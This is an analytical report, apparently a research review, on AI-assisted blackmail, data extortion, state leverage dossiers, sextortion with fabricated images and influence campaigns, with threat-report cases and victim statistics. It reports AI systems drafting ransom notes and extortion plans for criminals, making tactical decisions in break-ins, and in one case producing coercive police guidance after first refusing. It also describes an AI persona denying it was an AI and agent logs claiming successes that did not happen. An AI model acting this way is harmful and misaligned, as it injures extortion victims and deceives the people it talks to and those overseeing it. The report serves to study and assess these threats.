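The human partners were also easier to beat than professional scammers. They had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal jobs, whereas workers in scam compounds have months of practice and may face violence if they fail. The participants had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so the study doesn't show whether an AI could hold the attention of a stranger who was free to ignore it. Ten of the 32 people who began the main study dropped out, which Gressel and colleagues attribute to lack of time or interest.

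Some participants suspected the AI, usually because it seemed to know too much, but nearly all of them decided it was human. One asked directly and accepted the denial. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. The researchers think this was mostly hindsight, since people who had explained away odd moments during the week now saw them as clues.

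An ethics board approved the deception because it judged the risks to be no greater than those of everyday online messaging. The researchers screened participants for distress before the study, banned links and images, and had staff review the conversations twice a day. They had rules for stopping a conversation and referring the person to counselling. Afterwards they told everyone the truth and offered to delete their data. They report no cases of distress, although one participant said "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real".

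Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking victims. In one operation of about 300 people, 87 percent of the staff worked on first contact and building trust. All 34 people interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said that ChatGPT was part of the daily work, mainly for translating, polishing and drafting messages. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. They said forced labour was still cheaper than AI, though the researchers expect falling AI prices to change that. Senior staff always took over when it was time to get the money.

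### Why no experiment has tested blackmail

The same ethical standard that allowed the trust experiment would rule out an experiment on blackmail. A realistic test would need participants to believe that a stranger held a damaging secret about them and might publish it. If researchers warned them beforehand, the fear would disappear, along with most of what the experiment was meant to measure. If researchers explained only afterwards, participants would already have suffered distress, and some might have paid, confessed to a partner or harmed themselves. The researchers would also have to collect real secrets, which could leak.

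Researchers already use substitutes for real attacks when they study deceptions less dangerous than blackmail. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had people rate sample emails, because sending tailored ones to their intended targets raised substantial ethical concerns. In a similar study, people could rate how believable a blackmail threat looks. But calmly judging a threat to an imaginary person is very different from having one's own photographs at stake.

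In the closest thing to a direct test, Carlini and colleagues had a model search old company emails. It found an affair without human help, but the experiment did not show whether a threat based on the affair would have worked.

### How far the results apply to blackmail

The findings on profiling apply more directly to real misuse than those on deception or winning trust. Working out who wrote an anonymous post is the same task for a journalist, a stalker or a blackmailer, so making it easier helps all of them. The main uncertainty is how often it succeeds against people who are careful about their anonymity. Profiling also finds only what people have written where the attacker can read it, and much of what they would most fear having exposed is in private messages.

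The findings on trust apply to blackmail that begins with manipulation, as when a false friend persuades someone to send intimate pictures. An AI that can keep up a false identity for a week could plausibly help with this. The findings don't show how large the effect would be, because sending such a picture is a far bigger step than installing an app. Similarly, a tailored phishing email might help a criminal break into an account and steal private material, but click rates don't measure how many break-ins would succeed or turn up anything worth hiding.

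The findings don't carry over to the blackmail demand itself, because the participants in these studies clicked, chatted or installed something out of interest or because they liked the person asking. A blackmail victim pays to prevent harm, and usually has every reason to hate the person they are paying. If the secret is real and the victim believes the threat, a clumsy message may work as well as an eloquent one, because the victim pays mainly out of fear. On this view, AI would let blackmailers threaten more people without making each threat more likely to succeed, and experiments on persuasion would be of very little use in judging the danger. The senders of mass sextortion emails who apparently didn't track which threats worked may have thought the wording made little difference, or they may just have been careless.

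This is a good reason not to assume that a persuasive model would be an effective blackmailer, but persuasive skill probably still matters. Many threats are bluffs, and a bluffer has to be convincing. A frightened person may also hesitate, bargain or think of telling someone, and the blackmailer's next message could affect what they do. The interviews with scam workers give some indirect support. The workers said that the final stage required them to improvise and read the victim's emotions closely, and that their bosses gave it only to their most skilled people. But victims of investment fraud usually still hope to make money at that stage, so they are only loosely comparable to someone facing a threat.

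## Documented cases of AI used for extortion and for gathering leverage

Criminals have used AI assistants to extort organisations since at least 2025. In the most detailed accounts, AI agents (programs that carry out long series of tasks on their own) broke into networks, sorted the stolen files, estimated what the victim could afford and drafted the demand. People generally chose the targets and tried to collect the money. State security units have used the same assistants to compile files on individuals, including facts officials could use against them. Published reports rarely establish whether anyone paid, and they contain very little about chatbots blackmailing private people.

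### The August 2025 operation

A criminal used Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that writes and runs computer code, to carry out an extortion operation. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies, religious institutions and a defence contractor. The criminal threatened to publish victims' files rather than encrypting them and selling the key, as traditional ransomware attackers do. Backups, which let an organisation recover from encryption, can't prevent publication.

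Claude took part in every stage, including the break-ins. It helped decide which data to take, sorted thousands of personal records, and analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. It then drafted ransom notes using details from each victim's files. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic also mentions some above $500,000.

Reading stolen material had seemed to be one of the parts of blackmail that took the most work, and in this case the AI did it. Someone who knows a victim's finances can also set a demand close to the most that victim could pay. AI may therefore increase the money gained from each success as well as reduce the work each attempt takes.

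The criminal gave Claude the aim and the preferred methods, and falsely claimed to be doing authorised security testing. Anthropic describes the instructions as a guide that left tactical and strategic decisions to Claude. Its account doesn't show how often the criminal overruled those decisions.

Claude also wrote "profit plans" that compared extorting the organisation, selling the data to other criminals, and extorting individuals who appeared in it. In an example that Anthropic reconstructed for publication, the plan proposed blackmailing an organisation's major donors by threatening to disclose their donations. Anthropic doesn't report that the criminal tried this, or that any organisation paid. Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this kind of activity and shared technical details with the authorities.

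### Three operations from the September 2026 report

Anthropic's next major account of extortion covers activity that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The company tracks, under the code GTG-50014, several operators it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data in bulk and threatening to leak it unless the victim pays.

These operators took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from a technology provider and put it on a public website to pressure the company into paying. They also reached airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, and claimed that they could remotely control the car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. One affiliate used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

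An offender who breaks into a supplier can threaten, in a single demand, to expose all of its customers. Anthropic reports that criminals often do this when they breach companies that provide software over the internet.

The operators often gave the AI a general goal and let it find its own way around a system they didn't understand. One theft took hours from first access to bulk copying. Across the hacking cases in the report, people remained heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. ShinyHunters may have had expert human help with making money. Waqas (2026), in *US Ransomware Negotiator Suspected of Helping ShinyHunters Extort Victims*, reported that federal investigators suspected a professional ransom negotiator of helping to operate an extortion site, which the group had used to pressure nearly 100 organisations.

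GTG-50020 is a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology companies. After taking about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim, the criminal sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million, either as a ransom or by selling the data on criminal forums. Because an offender can take a ransom and still sell the data, the victim has less reason to pay. Anthropic doesn't report whether the criminal received anything. The same person later attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model.

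GTG-50029 is a lone French-speaking activist whose aim seems to have been exposure rather than money. In spring 2026, the activist went after European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic identified as targets. The stolen data included records of party donors and members, student applications (some from minors) and a mailbox of 15,000 messages. About 140,000 more records came from a platform for managing political campaigns and included people's political opinions.

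The activist worked alone and, with Claude's help, built a search engine that combined this material with tens of millions of rows of data, including national health identifiers and information from justice system breaches. The activist then published it on the dark web, a part of the internet that conceals who runs a site. Visitors could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement.

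Anthropic mentions no ransom demand, so publishing the service wasn't blackmail. But the service could help other people commit blackmail, because it does much of the work of finding and researching victims. Even without a demand, someone could lose a job or have a hostile stranger come to their door because of it. Closing the activist's access to Claude would not by itself take the published service offline.

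### AI in ransom negotiations

Israel National News' *Using AI agent* (2026) describes another case in which Russian hackers stole about half a million files from a major Israeli company, including bank details and personal information about its executives. While bargaining, the hackers asked an AI agent how much the company could pay. It suggested about $500,000, and they demanded that amount.

The company replied that its experts put the typical cost of such attacks at $60,000 to $80,000, and that it was willing to negotiate. The hackers passed the reply to the agent, which interpreted it as a sign that the company might pay and advised them on how to present the payment. In this account, the hackers could ignore the agent's advice.

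NEWSru.co.il's *Российский хакер поручил ИИ взломать сеть израильской компании и вести торг* (2026) attributes the attack to one hacker rather than a group. It reports that Gambit Security, the Israeli firm that investigated, considers this one of the first cases it has found in which AI helped prepare and conduct ransom negotiations. Neither the targeted company's name nor the outcome is public. The typical cost the company quoted was only 12 to 16 percent of the demand, which suggests that adding up criminals' opening demands would greatly overstate what they earn.

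Uren (2026) argues in *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* that experienced extortionists may gain more from AI in negotiations than in hacking. His main example is FulcrumSec, a group that breaks in by simple means and uses AI to analyse the data it steals. In June 2026, the group claimed to have taken 1.3 terabytes of data from Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The group initially demanded $25 million. It said that a team of AI agents had examined the company's private models for drug discovery, and that the stolen data could save a competitor three to five years of work.

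FulcrumSec also uses AI to write detailed reports on its thefts, which it gives to journalists and researchers to increase the pressure on victims. Its claims about Novo Nordisk should be treated with caution, because the group benefits if people believe the stolen data is valuable. The evidence on DragonForce, an older ransomware group, is weaker still. The firm GuidePoint Security believes DragonForce uses language models to make its pressure on victims, including its claim to have lawyers on staff, more convincing.

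Less established offenders have found it easier to break into systems than to make money from it. Uren describes one hacker who used AI to breach nine Mexican government agencies and another, in Ethiopia, who breached at least 14 companies. Both struggled to profit from their access. The security firm Sysdig found a ransomware attack that a language model ran from start to finish, but the model kept no key for unlocking the victims' files, and the ransom note gave an example payment address copied from Bitcoin's documentation.

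These failures support the theoretical argument that the difficulty of collecting payment limits blackmail even when preparing it takes little effort. Uren also reports that victims of data extortion are paying less often. Two groups, INC and Lynx, appear to be using AI to attack more organisations to make up for this, while FulcrumSec tries to get more from each victim. The argument from falling costs implied that there would be more attacks and smaller demands. The INC and Lynx strategy fits the expected rise in attacks, but a $25 million demand shows that AI can also be worth using against very rich targets.

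### Files of leverage compiled for states

A government may want information, obedience or silence rather than money, and it can collect leverage long before making a demand. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a China-based operation, GTG-14020, that compiled files on religious leaders and members of the Chinese diaspora. The targets included senior Catholic cardinals across Asia, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist organisations, followers of the Falun Gong spiritual movement and private citizens.

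The operators had Claude translate and summarise material from many sources and put it into standard templates. Each file recorded a person's activities connected with China, any scandals, and their *zhuashou* (literally "grab handle"), a Communist Party term for leverage that officials can exploit. The operators also collected birth dates, immigration dates and floor plans of religious buildings. Anthropic believes the operation was aligned with the Chinese government. It reports that a single office was producing thousands of investigations a month, work once done by many teams of analysts.

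The operators decided whom to investigate and what each file should contain, and Claude did the analysts' work of finding and arranging the facts. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone confronted a religious leader with the results, so the case is evidence only that the operators prepared for coercion.

A second operation, GTG-14010, went further by contacting people. It focused on Uyghurs, members of a mostly Muslim minority from Xinjiang in western China, who had joined the new Syrian army. The operator copied conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, then used Claude to turn them into profiles identifying people who might be vulnerable because of money trouble, separation from their families or political disillusionment. Claude also scored possible recruits by how approachable they seemed.

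The operator, who spoke no Arabic, then used Claude to plan approaches to people in Syria who might have access to the Uyghur units. Claude also wrote messages to them in the local dialect and translated their replies as they arrived. The operator offered some of them money for information. Anthropic suspects that the results went to an intelligence officer, and assesses, with only low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

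The profiles also showed which people still had relatives in Xinjiang. Only someone working with China's domestic security services could use that as leverage. Anthropic describes recruitment through deception and money, and reports no threat against a relative. Such a threat would not require a secret, because the police could detain a parent or sister even if the target had done nothing shameful.

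Another case, GTG-14021, covers three linked operations by people Anthropic connects to local police and state security bodies in China. Their targets included people petitioning the authorities in China, as well as dissidents, Uyghur advocacy groups and human rights organisations abroad. In one operation, Claude initially refused but then produced guidance that named ten private Chinese citizens for what the security services call "control". The measures included stopping them from presenting petitions, watching them closely and summoning them for coercive interviews. Anthropic linked this operation to a police academy student and doesn't report whether the police acted on the guidance.

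Criminal blackmailers are limited partly by the need to be believed and to collect the money. These limits are much weaker for states, because people already know that a security service can detain their relatives, and a state that wants silence or information has no payment to collect. By making analysis easier, AI may therefore add more to a state's ability to coerce people than to a criminal's, although the published cases don't show how often states have used the files they compiled.

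### Findings from Google and outside investigators

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on misuse of Google's Gemini models and on the company's work for victims of hacking. Like Anthropic, Google found people using AI to research their targets. Some asked for charts showing who worked in the finance, security and personnel departments of large companies. One tried to find out exactly which model of computer a high-value target used, and asked for photographs of the person using it.

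Google mentions extortion mainly as something that can follow a break-in, and describes research and troubleshooting as attackers' most common uses of AI. *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) describes an AI system that built and ran an attack in under six hours and stole thousands of logins. Stolen logins can lead to extortion, but no demand was reported. Google's findings therefore support Anthropic's account of how AI helps attackers prepare and break in, but give much less support to its account of AI setting and drafting demands.

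Evidence from outside the AI companies makes the technology look less capable. Gambit Security found 28 chat sessions between the ransomware group Aur0ra and an AI coding agent on a server the group had left exposed to the internet. Reuters reviewed data from the case, according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* reports that most of the agent's commands failed at the first attempt. Some worked after several revisions and others never did.

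A ransomware attack on European schools was also only partly automated. According to Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools*, a person at the keyboard carried out some parts and an AI agent ran others. A summary that lists only what an operation achieved can make the AI look more reliable than records like these suggest.

### Why private people are mostly missing

All the confirmed ransom demands described above went to organisations. In these cases, using AI to extort individuals appears only as an option in the profit plans from 2025. Data extortion still harms individuals, because the stolen files contain patients' records, employees' salaries and donors' names. But the criminal bargains with the organisation, and the people in the files may learn of it only later, if at all.

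In the closest large case involving conversations with private people, Anthropic found that a China-based company had used Claude to run a fraud with fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people, who paid to continue the conversations. Some users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. The operators made money by selling messages, and Anthropic describes no blackmail. But a system like this collects much of what a blackmailer would want to know, from people who believe they are confiding in a possible partner.

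The public record contains little individually tailored blackmail by chatbot, for several plausible reasons. A company can hire investigators who recover the attackers' files, but a private victim usually has only the messages and can't tell what wrote them. AI companies choose notable cases to publish, and a demand for a few hundred dollars is unlikely to be among them. The crime may also really be uncommon, because organisations can pay much more than individuals. The published cases aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that such blackmail is rare. The clearest evidence on individuals concerns sextortion with fabricated images, and it comes mainly from victims and the police.

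### How far to trust threat reports

Threat reports are most reliable about how offenders used the assistant. Anthropic can examine how an account used Claude, so its finding that Claude drafted ransom notes deserves considerable confidence. It is much less able to see what the victim did next or what the offender did with other tools. The dating company used models from several providers for separate tasks, so no single provider's records would have shown the whole operation. An offender who runs an open-weight model on a private computer may leave no record with any AI company.

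The number of published cases is also weak evidence of a trend. Anthropic described one large extortion operation in August 2025 and several in September 2026, but the later report covered about nine months of activity. The increase could reflect more crime, better detection or a change in what Anthropic chose to publish.

Investigators are also more likely to catch careless offenders. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the address of a server used in the thefts, and Gambit Security learned of the Aur0ra chats because the group had left its server open. More careful criminals are less likely to appear in reports and may use AI differently.

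Everyone who supplies the evidence has an interest in how it looks. When Anthropic describes Claude doing the work of a criminal team, it draws attention to both a danger and its product's capability. Describing the account bans makes the company look vigilant. But it also has reason to hide embarrassing failures, so its admissions that Claude complied with harmful requests are more credible than its praise for its own response. Security firms such as Gambit Security sell protection against the attacks they describe, and extortionists exaggerate what they have stolen.

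Independent checking is difficult because Anthropic seldom names the victims. The ransom note and profit plan it published in 2025 were simulations, so readers can't use them to judge the quality of the originals. The figure of 17 organisations is also somewhat uncertain, because the full report describes them as "potentially" affected and the shorter summary as targeted. Neither description means that all 17 lost data or received a demand.

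Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, shows how an investigator can make such claims easier to assess. Gambit Security recovered a server from a payment card theft campaign in which AI agents had compromised at least 27 companies in six days. Sela distinguishes between the stolen data found on the server, the compromises the firm checked on victims' websites, and the claims in the AI's own logs. The claims in the logs need particular care because an agent may report a success it didn't achieve.

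Uplift is harder still to establish, although Anthropic tries to judge it by how much AI increases the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Data extortion was already common, and FulcrumSec can break into companies without AI. Some of these crimes would probably have happened anyway, with more people or fewer victims. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that AI let one person or a small group do work that would previously have taken a team.

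Almost nothing is known about extortion payments. Victims often prefer to keep them private, and an AI company learns of them only if the criminal mentions them to the assistant. Without payment data, nobody can tell whether demands that an AI tailors to a victim's finances bring in more money than demands based on a person's guess.

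## Victim reports and police figures on sextortion with fabricated images

Young people often tell charities and hotlines that someone is threatening to publish sexual images of them, and some now say the images are fake. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) received about 50,000 reports of financial sextortion of minors in 2025 and will probably receive more in 2026. Hotlines in Britain and Canada describe growing use of fabricated images. None of the totals below separates blackmail with AI-generated images from other cases, so we can't tell from them how common it is.

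### What image generation changed

Blackmailers used to need a real intimate image, which they usually got by tricking or pressuring the victim into sending one. With image generators, they can fabricate one instead. Cybertip.ca, Canada's hotline for the online sexual exploitation of children, warned in October 2026 that offenders increasingly do this, often using only a profile picture. The warning, which Desai (2026) reports in *AI is being used to make sexualized deepfakes of teens*, describes a trend but gives no number of cases.

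Fabricated images could greatly increase the number of people who receive threats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stranger approaches 1,000 teenagers, 20 of them send a picture, and 10 of those pay. If he fabricates the pictures instead, he can threaten all 1,000, which is 50 times as many, and still collect from 10 people if only one in 100 pays. Advice never to send intimate pictures is still sensible, but following it no longer prevents the crime.

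The Jerusalem Post's *AI-powered sextortion scam targets high-profile Israelis and Americans* describes blackmailers who alter a recorded video call so that a man appears to have watched the abuse of a child. The account comes from the head of Cyvore, a security company, who also recommended its link-checking tool. He did not say how many victims there were, and he was guessing when he said that many would pay. Evidence about adult victims is generally scarce, because the organisations with the best figures deal with children.

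### What victims describe

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet, runs Report Remove with the helpline Childline. Young people in Britain can use the service to report sexual images of themselves and have them blocked. The IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove* describes boys who believed they were exchanging pictures with someone about their own age. Once a boy had sent one, the other person abruptly changed tone and demanded money. Blackmailers typically threaten to send the picture to family, friends or school, and some threats include false accusations of serious crimes.

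A victim of fabricated images may have had no such exchange. The threat can be the first sign that anything is wrong, even for a young person who has never shared a sexual picture with anyone.

Paying may not end the threats. A Canadian teenager who sent $500 asked the blackmailer whether it was over and learned that it was not. One case can't show how often this happens, but it fits the theoretical point that a blackmailer can't prove he has deleted every copy. Cybertip.ca says that many young people who contacted it had paid, and it advises victims to seek help rather than pay.

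Some offenders want more images rather than money, so figures on financial sextortion leave out part of the crime. The IWF sees this particularly in material showing older teenage girls.

### The latest counts

NCMEC runs the hotline to which American companies must report child sexual abuse material they find on their services. FRONTLINE's *A Canadian Teen Was Blackmailed After Sending Nude Images* (2026) reports that the centre had received more than 40,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2026 by August. At that rate, the full-year total would be about 60,000 to 69,000, or 20 to 37 percent more than in 2025, depending on whether the count covers eight or seven months. The FBI has also warned of a surge in financial sextortion of minors, but its warning is not a count. Coffren (2025), who heads NCMEC's Exploited Children Division, testified to the US Senate that the centre had published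 half-year figures for the first time because of dramatic increases in several crimes, including financial sextortion and the use of generative AI to exploit children.

Childlight, a research institute that studies child sexual abuse, reported a much larger number. Its November 2026 study found that AI-linked reports to the American hotline had risen from 4,700 to more than 400,000 in two years, according to IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026). Radar Digital's *Child exploitation and AI* (2026) notes that the reports cover different forms of AI use and that the study found gaps in data collection in 103 countries and territories.

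*全球AI兒童性虐待報告兩年激增8400%，深度偽造圖像成勒索工具* (2026), a Chinese-language news report from 星島日報, states in its headline that reports of AI child sexual abuse worldwide rose 8,400 percent in two years and that deepfake images have become a tool for extortion. Both claims can be true, but a reader could easily conclude that extortion rose by 8,400 percent, which the figure doesn't show.

The British numbers are far smaller but more detailed. Report Remove received 1,894 reports in 2025, and analysts confirmed illegal imagery in 1,175 of them. Since 2025, young people have also been able to say whether they think an image is fake. The IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026) gives 397 reports of suspected fakes for 2025 and 420 for the first half of 2026.

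| What the figure counts | Where and when | Number | Only blackmail? | Only AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial sextortion of minors | US hotline, 2025 | About 50,000 | Yes | No |
| Financial sextortion of minors | US hotline, 2026, by August | Over 40,000 | Yes | No |
| Child exploitation linked to AI | US hotline, 2025 | Over 400,000 | No | Yes |
| Confirmed reports with signs of extortion | Report Remove, UK, 2025 | 394 | Yes | No |
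| Reports with a suspected fake | Report Remove, UK, 2025 | 397 | No | No, includes other editing |
| Reports with a suspected fake | Report Remove, UK, first half of 2026 | 420 | No | No, includes other editing |

The IWF's *Sexually Coerced Extortion* records that the charity acted on 397 extortion reports across all its channels in 2025, 127 percent more than in 2024. The earlier figure of 397 counts something else, and the match is a coincidence.

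### How many sextortion cases involve a fake

In 221 of the 1,175 confirmed reports to Britain's Report Remove service in 2025, the young person thought at least some of the imagery was fake. Of the confirmed reports, 394 showed signs of extortion, but the published figures don't show how many of those also involved a suspected fake. The share could be anywhere from zero to 56 percent (221 ÷ 394). Publishing the overlap would give the actual share for Report Remove, though it would still rely on victims' judgment of whether the images were fake.

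Counts of AI-generated abuse images can't show how common sextortion with fabricated images is. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98 percent of those for which analysts recorded age and sex, but boys made 98 percent of the extortion reports to Report Remove in 2025. Most of the AI images that analysts find therefore probably don't come from the kind of blackmail that boys report. A blackmailer may also send a fake only to the victim, so analysts searching the web would never see it. The IWF (2026) says that AI-generated material is still a comparatively small share of what it handles, although the amount has grown very quickly.

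None of these figures is broken down by the program that produced the image, so they can't show how often blackmailers bypassed a mainstream assistant's safeguards.

### Who the offenders are

The Associated Press (AP) and the documentary series FRONTLINE traced the man who had blackmailed the Canadian teenager. He was Ayomide, a Nigerian student in his early twenties who said he was also apprenticing at a barbershop. He showed the reporters his chats with several victims and said he felt bad but had to make money.

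Nigerians call online fraudsters like Ayomide "Yahoo Boys". He and the others the reporters met had learned blackmail from friends. Some beginners live and work together under an experienced scammer who takes a share of their earnings. More than 90 percent of Nigerian workers lack stable, formal jobs, and many scammers see fraud as a way to get by until they can afford something better. Interpol and the charity International Justice Mission say organised groups are also getting involved. The charity has linked some reports involving children to scam compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos.

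In this account, people still do most of the work of sextortion. They share the methods with each other, talk to victims and arrange for other people's accounts to receive the money. The Canadian teenager's picture was real. Low pay may also slow the move to AI, and people who had worked in Southeast Asian scam compounds made the same point about forced labour there. However, young men who agree to talk to reporters may not be typical, and organised groups could be automating more.

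### The platform decisions that AP faults

The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Takeaways from the AP and FRONTLINE investigation into sextortion* (2026) sets out the case against the technology companies. Reports of financial sextortion on TikTok rose steeply after it began letting users exchange images in direct messages in 2025, according to data from Cybertip.ca. The timing suggests that the change may have contributed, but sextortion was also increasing elsewhere, and a comparison with similar platforms that made no such change would be stronger evidence. TikTok replied that it reminds users to share images only with people they trust, and that its messages are less attractive to criminals because they are not end-to-end encrypted.

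With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and receiver can read a message. Meta finished making it the default on Facebook Messenger in 2024, and NCMEC says the spread of encryption contributed to a 19 percent drop in reports that year. Meta says it delayed the change until it had developed safety features that work with encryption.

The fall in reports shows only that companies saw less abuse, so it doesn't establish AP's conclusion that increased privacy has made teenagers more vulnerable. AP also cites an Australian regulator's finding that Telegram and iMessage were among the services where under-18s most often reported threats of sexual extortion. That could reflect weaker protection or the number of young people who use them. The evidence better supports the conclusion that encryption makes the official totals a less reliable measure of the crime.

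Payment companies also face criticism because the scammers moved victims' money across borders through gift cards and other people's PayPal accounts. PayPal said it invests heavily in stopping suspicious activity and had deleted three such accounts identified by AP shortly after they were created.

### What surveys add

Surveys include people who never contacted a hotline. In a survey by researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Eau Claire and Florida Atlantic University, nearly 15 percent of American middle and high school students said they had been victims of sextortion, about three times the share a decade earlier. Australia's online safety regulator put the share at more than 10 percent among people aged 16 to 18, according to 9to5Mac, and over half of those victims said it had happened before they turned 16.

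Neither percentage separates fabricated images from real ones. *The state of sextortion in 2025* (2025), by the American child safety organisation Thorn, defines sextortion as a threat to share "private sexual images or videos" unless the victim meets demands. Someone threatened with a fake might answer no to a question in those words, because the image was not private and did not really show them. A better survey would ask respondents whether anyone had threatened to share a sexual image of them, and then whether they thought the image was real, altered or wholly invented.

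In the American survey, the share tripled over a decade that began well before image generators became widely available, so at least part of the growth must have a cause other than AI.

### Why the counts mislead

Most victims never appear in the official figures. Fifteen percent of the more than 25 million middle and high school students in the United States would be close to 4 million people, compared with about 50,000 reports in 2025. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the survey covers any time in a student's life and probably includes threats from former partners and classmates, while the reports cover one year and only demands for money. But these differences can't plausibly explain a gap this large. Many victims don't report because they are ashamed, and some services lack a clear way to report sexual extortion.

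The records also miss cases among the young people who do come forward, because the IWF counts a report as extortion only if the young person mentions it or the imagery makes it obvious. Its figures on fakes depend on what the young person believes. Those who have never sent a picture can be sure that a nude image is fake but usually can't tell whether AI produced it, while those who have sent several may not notice that a blackmailer altered one.

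The American totals depend heavily on which companies file reports. An earlier analysis by Thorn found that Instagram had submitted a clear majority of the reports of apparent sextortion, so a change in one company's detection could move the national figure. Reporting the online enticement of children was also voluntary for American companies until the REPORT Act of 2024 made it compulsory. Coffren groups financial sextortion with enticement, so part of the later rise may be cases that companies would not have reported before.

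Publicity also increases reporting. According to the IWF's *Think Before You Share Wins Two Major Sector Awards*, young people's reports to Report Remove rose by 77 percent around the time of a publicity campaign. In the IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026), Childline's director welcomed the increase in sextortion reports partly as a sign that more young people knew about the service and were willing to use it.

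Unlike under-reporting, duplicates inflate the totals, which count reports rather than victims. A young person can file several reports with Report Remove, and a company and a parent might both report the same threat to NCMEC.

### What the figures still support

Sextortion of young people has probably increased, since sources with different weaknesses all show a rise. Companies supply much of the American hotline's data, young people themselves supply the British data, and the student survey depends on neither. The British figures also allow a rough check on the effect of publicity. Extortion featured in 23 percent of confirmed reports in 2024, or about 148, and in 34 percent in 2025, or 394. If the share had stayed at 23 percent, general growth in reporting would have produced about 270. Roughly half of the increase came from extortion's larger share of reports, which greater awareness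 of the service doesn't readily explain, unless the publicity reached extortion victims in particular. According to the IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*, reports in 2026 have already passed the 2025 total, with 95 percent involving boys.

The evidence that fabricated images are becoming more common in blackmail is weaker. In the first half of 2026, young people in Britain reported suspected fakes at about twice the 2025 rate, but the question about fakes was new in 2025, and more of them may have noticed it since. The reports also cover fakes made for any purpose, not only blackmail. Cybertip.ca's warning is specifically about blackmail and also suggests an increase. An increase is therefore likely, but its size is unknown.

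The harm is much better established than the role of AI. Paul Raffile, a cybersecurity analyst, has counted more than 60 people under 18 worldwide who died by suicide after financial sextortion since the end of 2021. His count doesn't separate real images from fabricated ones, and it would miss deaths that nobody connected with blackmail. In the American student survey, sextorted teenagers were nine times more likely to attempt suicide. Part of that difference may be because young people who are already struggling are easier to exploit. In Thorn's research, one in seven victims had harmed themselves because of the experience, as had 28 percent of LGBTQ+ victims. In the United States, anyone in crisis can call or text 988.

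Victims can be distressed by a sexual image of themselves even when they know it is fake. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, the children's charity that runs Childline, says that young people who contact the helpline about fabricated sexual images are often frightened, ashamed and unsure where to get help.

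## Manipulation campaigns found by AI companies, and how far they reached

Unlike blackmail victims, people who read covert propaganda usually don't know they are being targeted, so most of what the public knows about political manipulation with AI assistants comes from the companies that run them, mainly Anthropic and OpenAI. In most of the campaigns these companies disclosed in 2026, the posts drew little response from real people. Those that spread further generally did so through radio stations, news sites or local staff who didn't know whom they worked for. Scams, such as the dating app fraud, found an audience more easily.

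### What the Breakout Scale measures

Both companies rate most campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, now an investigator at OpenAI, published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. Its six categories describe how far material spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it.

| Category | How far the material spreads |
|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform |
| Two | It appears on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform, but goes no further |
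| Three | It spreads through several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media carry it |
| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

If, for example, 200 fake accounts on X post an invented story and only other fake accounts share it, the campaign is in Category One. If the operators copy the story to Facebook and Telegram and real people still ignore it, the campaign moves to Category Two. It reaches Category Three when members of real groups on those platforms start sharing the story, and Category Four when a newspaper prints it.

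Spread is only a rough guide to audience size. A planted article in a small newspaper can put a campaign in Category Four even if hardly anyone reads it, while a post that 150,000 people see on a single platform may rank much lower. The scale also doesn't measure whether anyone believed the story.

### Four campaigns that used Claude

Anthropic described nine influence operations in its September 2026 threat report. It put one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. It did not rate the ninth, in which people working for Russian state media used Claude to write for outlets that already had audiences.

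One of the largest campaigns, GTG-54002, was a commercial service. Anthropic traced it to a French digital advertising agency, which used Claude to write for about 70 fake local news sites. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Many were real journalists' stories that Claude had rewritten with a political slant, sometimes in opposite directions for different audiences. The network changed sides according to who was paying, and Anthropic couldn't identify the customers.

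Most of these articles drew little visible response, and Anthropic put the network in Category Two. Its most popular page covered the Democratic Republic of Congo, the subject of 318 articles. But fake personas with ties to that country were following the network's accounts, so the page's popularity may not reflect real readers.

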